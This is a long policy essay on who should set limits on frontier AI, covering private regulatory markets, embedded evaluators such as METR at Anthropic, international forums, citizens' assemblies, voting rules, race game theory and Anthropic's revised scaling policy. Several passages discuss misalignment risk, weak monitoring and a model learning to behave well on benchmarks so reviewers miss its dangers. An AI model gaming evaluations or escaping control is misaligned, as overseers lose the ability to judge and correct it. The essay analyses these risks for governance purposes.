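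Using private regulators partly addresses Hayek's worry that officials know too little to regulate well. Officials don't need to know the best way to test a model, because private regulators have a commercial reason to invent better ways. These regulators might build monitoring hardware or new risk assessment tools, and sell companies a cheaper way to reach the same level of safety. Amodei would accept a version of this system for testing frontier models.

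But an AI company will also be tempted to hire the most lenient inspector. The credit-rating firms that Gomez describes had a similar problem, and more competition could have made it worse. To prevent this, Hadfield and Clark would let private regulators compete on price or convenience, but not on how well they achieve public goals. The government would hold all of them to the same outcomes.

Judging inspectors by their results works when the outcome is easy to observe, such as the amount of a pollutant in a river. It works badly for rare disasters. Suppose the models approved by a strict inspector carry a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year, and those approved by a lax one carry a 1% chance. After ten years, the strict inspector has a 99% chance of a clean record and the lax one has a 90% chance, so the government would usually see no difference between them.

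A government could instead measure something that happens more often, for instance by giving every inspector a test model with a known dangerous ability and seeing who finds it. This would require officials with some technical skill, so the government would still have to understand AI under a regulatory market. In an updated version of *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that such markets won't always work. They also note that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who had long wanted to leave AI regulation to industry, called in 2024 for a market in AI testing companies.

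### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators already exist because they need no new law. The company still writes and enforces the limit, but outsiders can check what it does. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. The company therefore shows the evidence to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. Evaluators shouldn't own shares in Anthropic or depend on it financially.

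In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes agreements it made in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms of such arrangements determine what evaluators can tell the public, and those terms changed a good deal within a few weeks.

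| Arrangement | What the evaluators can see | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | Anthropic's internal risk report | The whole review, or any part of it |
| METR's November review of Anthropic | A private version of the report and extensive other data | Non-public information, though METR may disclose that redactions occurred and whether they mattered |
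| Six METR staff inside Anthropic | Roughly what an employee sees | Certain sensitive findings, but not a whole report |
| Four groups at OpenAI | Whatever each group's agreed scope covers | Confidential information; OpenAI can also ask for a delay |

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, treats the company's lack of a veto over reviews as the main news. It is a gain, because a company with a veto can let the public see only the favourable reviews. Redaction is harder to abuse if the evaluator may reveal that something important is missing. But delaying a review can matter as much as vetoing it when the model is about to go on sale.

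In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

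Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing. Even these terms, the weakest in the table, produced an unflattering conclusion that outsiders could not have reached from published material. The outcome is reassuring about Anthropic's conduct in this case but less reassuring about AI, since a model that is safe because it is weak will stop being safe when it improves.

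In November, METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated AI research. METR published the review nearly four months after the date it was assessing, too late to change the original decision, though the finding could still improve the next one.

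Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR's staff have social ties to people at AI companies, and METR shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with ties that close would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR is also small, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges wrote this in September, a month before Anthropic announced the terms of its arrangement with METR. The terms give METR more freedom to publish, but six people still can't watch everything that thousands of employees do, and no law stops Anthropic from ending the arrangement.

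The METR researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An accountant can compare a company's books with accounting standards, but an AI evaluator often has no equivalent standard. This is a reason to publish the evidence itself, so that other researchers can argue about it and develop better standards. It also means that governments should not treat even an independent evaluator's approval as proof of safety.

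### International bodies

Even a well-designed American standards body would leave Americans setting the limits. Nguyen and colleagues expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let an industry-funded American organisation set international standards, so they propose reserving seats for allied governments from the start.

Sam Altman proposes an international forum for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. According to Axios's summary, the United States would lead the forum, which would set safety standards and certify countries and companies. It would enforce its standards by making access to frontier models and markets depend on compliance.

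That threat is strongest against countries that have no comparable models of their own. China is a difficult case because, according to Kahn, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model in July 2026 that was almost as good as the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Losing access to American models would harm China less than it would harm most countries. Kahn also notes that a country could build a dangerous model for its own military, which does not need the American market.

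IAEA inspectors can detect and report a violation, but the UN Security Council decides on penalties, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Inspection probably works best on countries that want to prove they are complying. That may still help a lot if everybody keeps racing on AI because they fear a rival's secret progress.

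Britain has a broader and looser plan. In a November 2026 statement titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would commit governments to human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Governments would write the principles together, but they would still have to agree on who does the checks and what happens to a country that breaks the principles. According to Business Quarter, Burnham has indicated that the principles should come before a British AI law, so slow negotiations could also delay rules in Britain.

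### Two days before launch

Suppose Alder, the imaginary company from the last section, plans to launch a new model on Thursday. On Tuesday an outside evaluator finds that the model can break into hospital networks without human help. Alder's managers think a filter will be enough and want to go ahead.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator can do | Who can stop the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's body, voluntary stage | Report the danger to Alder and the body | Alder |
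| Hassabis's body, mandatory stage | Fail the model | The standards body, within the United States |
| Google's FARO, early stage | Warn Alder | Alder, because the scheme relies on its own attestation |
| Regulatory market | Withhold approval, if the law requires approval before release | The licensed inspector, or the government |
| Embedded evaluator | Warn Alder and publish, subject to redactions | Alder |
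| Altman's forum | Report that Alder has broken the standards | Alder, or a government that acts on the report |
| Manchester Compact | Disclose the danger | Alder, or its own government |

In most of these arrangements Alder can still launch on Thursday, even though outsiders know more than they would if the company had only tested itself. Publishing the findings might shame the company into waiting, but the evaluator can't describe the weakness in detail without helping attackers, and lawyers could easily spend two days arguing over redactions.

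The mandatory version of Hassabis's plan does best here. Its testers would probably have found the problem earlier, since they could have had the model for up to 30 days. But if they found it only on Tuesday, they would need the right to extend the review, which Hassabis doesn't mention. A regulatory market would need a rule against changing inspectors during a review, because otherwise Alder could take the model to another inspector that approves of the filter.

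A law could close the gap with a short emergency hold. Any licensed evaluator who found a danger above a defined level could postpone a launch for, say, 14 days, and one named authority, rather than the evaluator, would then have to make the final decision. A false alarm would delay Alder's launch by two weeks. Evaluators would also need protection from retaliation, because Alder would be unlikely to rehire one who had postponed its launch.

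### Who answers for a mistake

Opponents of divided authority say that it leaves nobody responsible. Under Google's early scheme, if Alder's model did shut down hospitals, Alder could point to its attestation, and the auditor could show that Alder had followed its own procedures. The FARO would have its confidential report, and the agency would have supervised the FARO. All four could have done their jobs without anybody judging whether the model was safe.

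A single regulator is easier to blame, but it can hide its mistakes more easily if nobody else sees the evidence. The sensible compromise is to let several groups examine a model and disagree in public, while the law names one body that must decide, give its reasons and defend them in court. Keeping existing liability law, as Amodei proposes, would also stop companies from using a certificate to avoid liability for harm.

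### How many vetoes

The other common complaint is delay. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Zuckerberg thinks the United States could lose its lead if a release is held back "even by a month". A chain of approvals could take much longer. Three 30-day reviews take 90 days if they run one after another, but 30 if they run at the same time. People who want AI to slow down may not object even to 90 days, though they should still prefer a delay that somebody uses to make the model safer.

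More vetoes also change the mistakes that a system makes. Imagine three reviewers who each wrongly reject 10% of safe models and miss the danger in 30% of dangerous ones. If their errors are independent, the results depend heavily on how many of them it takes to block a model:

| Rule | Safe models blocked | Dangerous models released |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 10% | 30% |
| Any one of three can block | 27% | 3% |
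| Two of three must agree to block | 3% | 22% |

For a danger like biological weapons, where one release could kill many people, the second rule is probably worth its false alarms. For smaller and reversible harms, the third rule blocks far fewer safe models and still catches more dangerous ones than a single reviewer would. Real reviewers would do worse than the table suggests, because their errors wouldn't be independent. If all three use the same benchmarks, and a model has learned to behave well on those benchmarks, they will tend to miss the same danger. A second reviewer is therefore more useful if they use different methods than if they repeat the same test.

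## The case for public agreement first

People who want public agreement first argue that because the most powerful AI systems could harm anyone on Earth, the decision to build them needs consent from far more people than executives and officials. They object that a company, a regulator and an outside evaluator can check one another carefully and still decide among themselves how much danger everyone else should live with.

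### Who bears the risk

Customers consent to a product when they buy it, but their consent can't justify a risk to their neighbours. A patient who distrusts a new drug can refuse it, but people who never use AI can't refuse an epidemic that a stranger started with a model's help, and they would also suffer if a superintelligence escaped control.

In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a statement calling on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI. The political theorist Hélène Landemore criticises the statement in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, pointing out that it mentions society only once, as a beneficiary.

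Expertise settles only part of the question. Suppose researchers agreed that a system had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 50% chance of curing most cancers. They would have no special authority to say whether the benefit justified the risk, and a dying patient and a healthy student might reasonably disagree.

Some writers object to concentrated power over AI even when it causes no harm. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) points out that the same firm trains a model, owns the infrastructure it runs on and rewrites the rules for using it. Users are subject to decisions they can't see or vote on, however kind the managers are. One Project's *How to Make AI* would give the public power over AI's profits and ownership as well as a say over its limits.

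But a delay can also harm people who haven't agreed to it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If AI can bring such cures forward, a delay means that some people will die waiting for them. Anyone who demands consent before development therefore has to explain why a ban doesn't need consent as well. The usual answer is that people can reverse a delay but not an extinction. That is a good answer for superintelligence, but a much weaker one for an ordinary new model that carries little risk of disaster.

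### Three meanings of consensus

People who ask for consensus on AI may be asking for any of three things:

- **Informed majority support.** More than half of the public agrees after hearing the evidence. An ordinary poll measures support but not how well informed it is. In five American polls from 2026, between 55% and 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*.
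- **Agreement across most groups.** A proposal has support within each main party, region or community, so that no large part of society feels that the rest imposed it.
- **Agreement among nations.** Governments accept a common rule, whether or not they have asked their citizens.

A proposal can pass one of these tests and fail another. Imagine a country in which 45% of voters support party A, 40% support party B and 15% support neither. In that country, 80% of A's voters, 35% of B's and 60% of the rest want a pause in AI development. The pause has a comfortable overall majority of 59%, but almost two-thirds of B's voters don't want it.

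*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has endorsements from the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America. These organisations disagree about a lot, so their agreement is impressive. But their leaders signed it, and nobody knows how many of their members would have signed too.

Agreement among nations can fail even when voters want it. Kornbluh (2026) reports in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that President Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology. Most Americans who answered the 2026 polls seem to favor some control.

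### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known demand for public agreement is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only with "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and controllably.

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the most prominent signatories, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Prince Harry, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and several religious leaders also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called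 them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

The total later reached 71,390 signatures, or about one person in 115,000 worldwide. People with very different politics were able to accept the same sentence, but the signatories chose themselves, so the signatures can't show that the public as a whole agrees with it.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the proposal, said that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and only requires adequate safety measures. His description fits the scientific condition but leaves out the requirement for public support. If every expert agreed that a superintelligence was safe and most people still didn't want it, the prohibition would stay. Supporters of public consent want this second condition so that people can refuse even a safe superintelligence, for example because they fear for their jobs or don't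 want to live alongside something so much cleverer than they are.

The statement doesn't define "strong", specify which public has to agree, or say who would judge whether either condition has been met. This matters because people can interpret the same poll result differently. Hardin reports that in the institute's own poll, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5% supported unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, then claimed that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". His figure counts everyone who didn't choose unregulated development, including people with no opinion, as an opponent of the race. If 64% of people came to favour superintelligence, its developers would surely call that strong public buy-in, but the institute might not.

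### Landemore's assembly

Landemore wants an institution that could make such a judgment. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay written with Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, begins with why AI companies find it hard to slow down. American companies race each other, and the United States races China. Each race makes the other worse, because companies cite China when they argue against binding rules.

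Landemore and Tang compare both races to a stag hunt, a parable from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the others go hungry. Nobody prefers the hare, but a hunter who stops trusting the others will take it. The stag stands for a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare stands for the lead that one company or country can gain by racing on.

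A small change in how much companies trust each other can reverse what every company does. As an invented example, suppose a company values a shared slowdown at 10 and racing at 4, and gets nothing if it slows down while a rival races. With one rival, it should slow down if it thinks the rival is more than 40% likely to do the same. With four rivals, it needs all four to slow down. If it thinks each is 80% likely to do so, the chance that all four will is 0.8⁴, or 41%, and slowing down is just worthwhile. If it thinks each is 75% likely, the chance falls to 32% and it should race.

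Landemore and Tang conclude that the competing parties need assurance rather than force. Someone they all find credible must verify that each is holding back. Embedded evaluators can verify some of this, but the companies engage them and define the risk thresholds, so a rival government has little reason to believe their reports. Landemore and Tang want the pace of AI development to be set by a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

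If an assembly's members are chosen by lottery, no company or party can pick them. A worldwide lottery for 1,000 seats, allocated by population, would fairly represent the people at risk, with roughly 180 Indians, 170 Chinese and 40 Americans. This might not reassure the US government, since the US has most of the frontier companies but would hold about 4% of the seats. Members from authoritarian countries would also need protection to speak freely.

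**Mandate.** In the August essay, Landemore would ask the public what AI should do, what it should never do, and who should govern it. The answers would form a global constitution for AI, written in three stages:

1. AI models consult a very large number of people and produce a draft within months. The results also show where regions disagree.
2. People deliberate with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators, and correct the draft.
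3. Countries hold citizens' assemblies and, where possible, referendums. A global assembly then ratifies, amends or replaces the text.

If AI develops too quickly for the later stages to happen, the world will at least have the draft. No court could enforce the constitution, but Landemore compares it with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners invoke and which gained influence over decades. A country that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or favourable deals on chips. Other governments would have to impose these penalties, so the constitution would depend on the same governments that have so far failed to agree.

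The consultation would run on ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI, because no government can reach so many people at once. The companies would therefore operate the tool that turns public opinion into a text about limiting them. Landemore also cites *The Economist*, which found that AI models often express more extreme values than the average person in the 88 countries it used for comparison. She proposes using several models, so that their disagreements are recorded, and letting people replace the draft in the later stages. She wants the United Nations to convene the last assembly to keep the companies from controlling the process.

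The assembly would also need public money and official standing, which come from governments. It could still be independent, since governments also pay judges who rule against them. But judges have secure salaries and terms, and an assembly would need similar protection before it announced anything the government disliked.

### Austin's three requirements

In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (2026), Mackenzie Austin argues that any system of AI governance must at least be representative, transparent and accountable, but doesn't insist on an assembly. The current arrangement fails all three conditions. A handful of executives and officials substitute their preferences for the public's, they meet in private, and voters have no direct way to hold them responsible.

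Austin's main example is the White House accord. It appears to permit regular meetings between the companies on safety standards, which antitrust law might otherwise forbid. But the morning after the signing, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission revealed an investigation into several of the signatories. Austin thinks this arrangement, which no legislature chose, lets the administration approve the cooperation it likes and threaten the companies over cooperation it dislikes, including a joint slowdown.

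The companies' own alternative is little better. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which they would fund, to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. Like Hassabis's proposed body, it is modeled on FINRA, but Austin notes that no federal agency would oversee it.

The requirements can conflict. An assembly chosen by lot is more representative than Congress, whose members are older and richer than the people they represent, but only Congress is accountable to voters at elections. An assembly that makes recommendations and a legislature that must respond in public would together satisfy Austin's conditions better than either alone, although the legislature could still reject the recommendations.

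### What developers have promised

Some developers also say that the public should decide. Daly (2026) reports in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* that OpenAI has called for democratic processes to settle key decisions about AI. In November, OpenAI's leaders likewise called for society to set the final limit on superintelligence.

Amodei wrote in September that society "must have a say in how this technology is used", and that pacing would give the public more time to deliberate. This is a smaller role than having a say in whether a company builds the technology. In the title of his plan's second step, "Democratic Coordination", "democratic" refers to the countries where the companies are based. Those companies would agree on safety standards and limits, with government support where the law requires it.

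Neither statement gives the public binding power. If a citizens' assembly voted against the next big training run, OpenAI and Anthropic could both go ahead. Austin notes that Sam Altman told an interviewer that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Many people may agree with him, but under OpenAI's principle this sort of judgment would not be his to make.

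The companies' experiments with public input have had the same limitation. In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams to develop ways of consulting people about AI. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* calls participation in that programme purely advisory and likens it to market research. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* adds that the companies choose the questions, so the most important ones may never come up. Anthropic used principles from about 1,000 Americans to train an experimental model in 2023, but Landemore says that a small internal team, with a few outside experts, wrote the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026.

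Advice can still change minds, and a company that publishes a recommendation and then ignores it does some damage to its reputation. A company could also go beyond advice without a new law. Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas once proposed that a worldwide citizens' assembly should replace OpenAI's appointed board members or sit beside them, according to Democracy Without Borders. Such a body could have real control over one company, though none over its rivals. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) offers milestones for judging how democratic a company's decisions are. A cruder test is whether public objection can make the company stop.

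### The price of agreement

Any binding power needs a voting rule. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explained how to choose one. They imagined people who pick a rule before they know which side they will be on in later votes. Each person faces two kinds of cost:

total cost(k) = external cost(k) + decision cost(k)

Here k is the number of people who have to agree. External costs are the harm a person suffers from what others decide or do, and they fall as k rises because a majority finds it harder to impose on a minority. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise with k, and steeply near unanimity, because the last few people can hold out for large concessions. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs, so it depends on the decision. Buchanan and Tullock saw no reason to favor a simple majority in general.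 Where a bad decision could ruin people, their reasoning supports requiring more people to agree, which is why it appeals to those who want broad consent for superintelligence.

If each of seven negotiating parties accepts a proposal with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the chance that at least k accept is the sum of C(7, i) × 0.8ⁱ × 0.2⁷⁻ⁱ for i from k to 7. Here C(7, i) is the number of ways to choose i parties from seven.

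| Parties that must accept | Chance of agreement |
|---|---|
| 4 of 7 (simple majority) | 97% |
| 5 of 7 | 85% |
| 7 of 7 (unanimity) | 21% |

Each party has an 80% chance of accepting the proposal, but if all of them must agree, it passes 21% of the time. Real negotiators would succeed more often because they can amend a proposal until the last party accepts. However, the amendments take time and often weaken the proposal.

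### What happens without agreement

A high bar for public agreement protects people only from things that need approval. If a company can build a dangerous system without asking anyone, requiring everybody to agree before stopping it protects the company and leaves the people in danger without a veto.

So the effect of the bar depends on the default, which is what happens if the parties fail to agree. The table gives the chance that development continues when each of seven parties is equally likely to want it to continue or to stop.

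| Parties that must agree | Default: development continues unless they agree to stop it | Default: development stays banned unless they agree to allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 of 7 | 77% | 23% |
| 7 of 7 | 99% | 1% |

The parties hold the same views in both columns. Under a simple majority the default makes no difference, but under unanimity it determines almost every outcome. A high threshold for agreement favours developers if development continues without agreement, and their opponents if a ban stands without it.

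"Society must agree first" is ambiguous because it could mean agreeing to build superintelligence or agreeing to limit it. A developer who says there is no consensus for a limit and a campaigner who says there is no consensus for superintelligence may both be right about public opinion, but they disagree about what should happen until people agree. The Statement on Superintelligence would ban development until people agree to allow it. Under the companies' plans, development generally continues while people talk, unless the companies have already accepted a limit.

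Companies may currently build what they like unless a law stops them. Supporters of the statement would have to change that first, which in the United States would require winning a vote in Congress under its existing rules. The lack of consensus for superintelligence can't replace that vote.

### Holdouts, delay and other countries

Critics object that requiring consensus gives every party a veto. A small group could block a technology that would help billions of people, or withhold its consent until it received some unrelated favour. This is true of unanimity, but hardly anybody proposes that. A rule of five in seven, or two-thirds of an assembly, leaves no single party with a veto. Supporters can also reply that vetoes already exist, since any one frontier company can wreck a voluntary slowdown by refusing to join. The objection has more force against a phrase like "strong public buy-in",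 because people who oppose the technology can always say that support isn't strong enough yet. Whoever writes such a condition into law should specify how much support is required, and who decides whether it has been reached, before anyone knows the result.

The complaint about speed is harder to dismiss. Landemore accepts that the world may not have time for a full global assembly, which is why the quick consultation comes first. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* offers a useful way to divide the work. Assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and working slowly helps them do this. They don't normally have to diagnose a technical emergency. An assembly might spend six months deciding what chance of catastrophe is acceptable, and an agency could then apply the answer to a new model within days. This works only if the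 assembly starts before the emergency. The default matters too, because a slow assembly delays the benefits of AI if there is a ban, but may decide after the system is already running if there isn't.

Finally, one country's public can't bind developers in another, any more than its laws can. Landemore and Tang reply that the United States and China race mainly because each fears the other, so reliable proof of restraint would remove the reason to race. That holds if both governments prefer a shared slowdown to a lead of their own, as in a stag hunt. But according to Hendrix, President Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". A government that believes this doesn't have that preference, and would have more reason to speed up if it learned that its rival had slowed down.

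Supporters could make an international agreement easier by asking fewer countries to join. If each government independently has an 80% chance of accepting, the chance that all accept is 64% for two countries but only about 1% for twenty. A deal between the United States and China would cover most frontier AI development, and it may be the only deal that could be reached quickly. But it would also let two governments decide how much risk the rest of the world must bear, which the demand for public agreement was supposed to prevent.

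## Do companies keep limits when rivals may not?

The case for letting companies set limits assumes that a company will keep a limit that puts it at a disadvantage, even if a rival might ignore that limit. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others do, shows why this is difficult. AI companies' actions since 2023 show how far they manage it in practice.

### A race between two companies

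Imagine two companies that each choose between holding back and racing. The table shows what each outcome is worth to them, in invented units.

| | Company B holds back | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Company A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. So A does better by racing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

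Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company does better by racing even when it is certain its rival will hold back. Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt, which is less harsh because a company that trusts its rival to hold back wants to do the same.

A penalty can change the result. Suppose an inspector catches a racing company with probability p and makes it pay f. Racing then costs p × f on average, and holding back becomes the better choice when both of these are true:

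3 > 4 − p × f (if the rival holds back)

0 > 1 − p × f (if the rival races)

Both require p × f > 1, where p is the chance that an inspector catches a violation and f is the penalty. If inspectors catch a quarter of violations, the penalty must exceed 4, which is more than a company can gain by winning the race outright. If they catch 80%, it need only exceed 1.25. The White House accord provides for auditors but no fines, so it may raise p, but f is still limited to the damage from bad publicity.

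The model leaves out a good deal, including reputation, which can partly replace a fine. If racing drives away customers and researchers worth more than 1 to a company, the company does better by holding back, even without an inspector. Amodei's idea of a "race to the top" relies on this effect.

Companies also choose repeatedly whether to hold back or race. Suppose each holds back until it discovers that the other has raced, and then races forever. A company that races first gets 4 per round until its rival notices and 1 per round after that, instead of 3 throughout. If each round is worth w times the one before it, and the rival needs n rounds to notice, holding back is the better choice when wⁿ > 1/3. With w at 0.6, that is true if the rival notices within two rounds but not if it needs three. Repetition also gives a company no reason to hold back if it expects fully automated AI research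 to give it a permanent lead, because its rival's later response would no longer matter.

A company's choice also depends on how dangerous it believes racing is. Suppose A's managers think that racing alone would add a risk they count as a loss of 2. Racing alone is then worth 2 to them instead of 4, and they will hold back as long as B does. But if B is already racing, they may think that joining in adds hardly any risk, and they will race too. This makes the game a stag hunt, in which trust matters again. The same reasoning also gives companies an easy excuse to race. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that each company might believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going.

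The companies' statements sound more like a stag hunt. Felstead quotes Anthropic as expecting that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Amodei and Altman agreed that AI development needs to slow down. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same thing, because it gains when its rivals slow down, whatever it plans to do itself.

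In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all AI companies to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but Felstead notes that no company paused. He thinks none could be confident that the others would follow. That is probably part of the reason, but some companies may have disagreed with the request. Amodei writes that a pause made little sense then, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available at the time.

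### What became of the White House pledges

Seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and nine more companies signed later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what all 16 had done by the end of 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from insiders. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 scores, which the whole team then settled. A company got a point only if its published documents showed that it had done what it promised.

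The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The results also varied a great deal from one promise to another:

| Promise | Companies that showed they had kept it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
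| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Share safety information with governments | 2 |
| Detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company described what its models can do, which also helps sell them. Protecting the weights from theft costs money and impresses few customers, and 11 companies published no evidence of it. The average score for that commitment was 17%. (The paper also reports 22.9%, but that is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and none of the other five met all three indicators.) But cost can't be the whole explanation, because helping citizens understand AI is cheap and no company earned the point for it. Some of the promises were also so vague that a company could hardly tell what would count as keeping them.

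A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promises. Companies had promised to publish only some of this information, and there are good reasons to keep security measures private. Several signatories also build few models of their own, so promises about model weights hardly applied to them.

A high score is even weaker evidence of restraint. None of the eight commitments set a point at which a company had to delay or stop a model, so a company could have scored 100% while developing models as fast as it could. The scores measure whether companies do useful safety work alongside their ordinary business. Many do, and the companies at the frontier do more than the rest.

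Safety frameworks went further, because some of them specified when a company would stop. They were the core of the commitments companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in 2024. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, counts 12 companies that have adopted one, beginning with Anthropic. Keeping a framework once that becomes expensive is a much harder test than publishing one, and Anthropic's framework has the best-documented history.

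### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to pause. However, the policy always had an exception for what rivals might do, and Williams and Freund trace how that exception grew.

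| Version | If Anthropic can't make a model safe enough | How rivals can change this |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | It pauses | It might loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0, October 2024 | It pauses | It might lower its safeguards if a rival passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
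| 3.0, February 2026 | It no longer promises to pause | It adopts some stronger safeguards only if rivals do too, or if it has a clear lead |

Anthropic's behaviour depends on its rivals in both of the later versions, but the default has changed. The company kept strict safeguards under version 2.0 unless it had evidence that a rival was careless, whereas under version 3.0 it keeps weaker ones until it has evidence that rivals are careful. Rivals' behaviour is usually unknown, so version 2.0 would usually lead to strict safeguards and version 3.0 to weaker ones.

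Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- **Unclear thresholds.** The company often couldn't tell whether a model had become dangerous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. Such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.
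- **Politics.** Governments had acted slowly, and American policy had shifted toward competitiveness and growth.
- **Safeguards that one company can't provide.** Anthropic cites a report from RAND, a research organisation, which found that the highest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from the national security community.

Williams and Freund describe another problem with the old policy. Once Anthropic declared that a model had crossed a high threshold, it had to take very expensive measures or even pause, which gave it a reason not to declare this.

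An Anthropic executive put the competitive reason more bluntly, saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Company A reasons the same way in the game. Competition explains why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause, but some of the policy probably needed rewriting anyway. Its thresholds were unclear, and even a company with no rivals would struggle to interpret those biology tests.

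Anthropic did not weaken its existing safeguards. It still promises, whatever its rivals do, to keep the filters and security controls it introduced in 2025 against chemical and biological weapons, which it had found manageable on its own. It also began publishing regular risk reports, which can cover models it uses only internally, and promised to try to match a rival's more effective safeguards if the cost is similar.

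Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's revision at first but came to see it more favourably. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, and they would rather a company be honest about its constraints than leave in place a promise it won't honour. They still worry that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without becoming more open in return. OpenAI's framework already had a similar exception for rivals in 2025.

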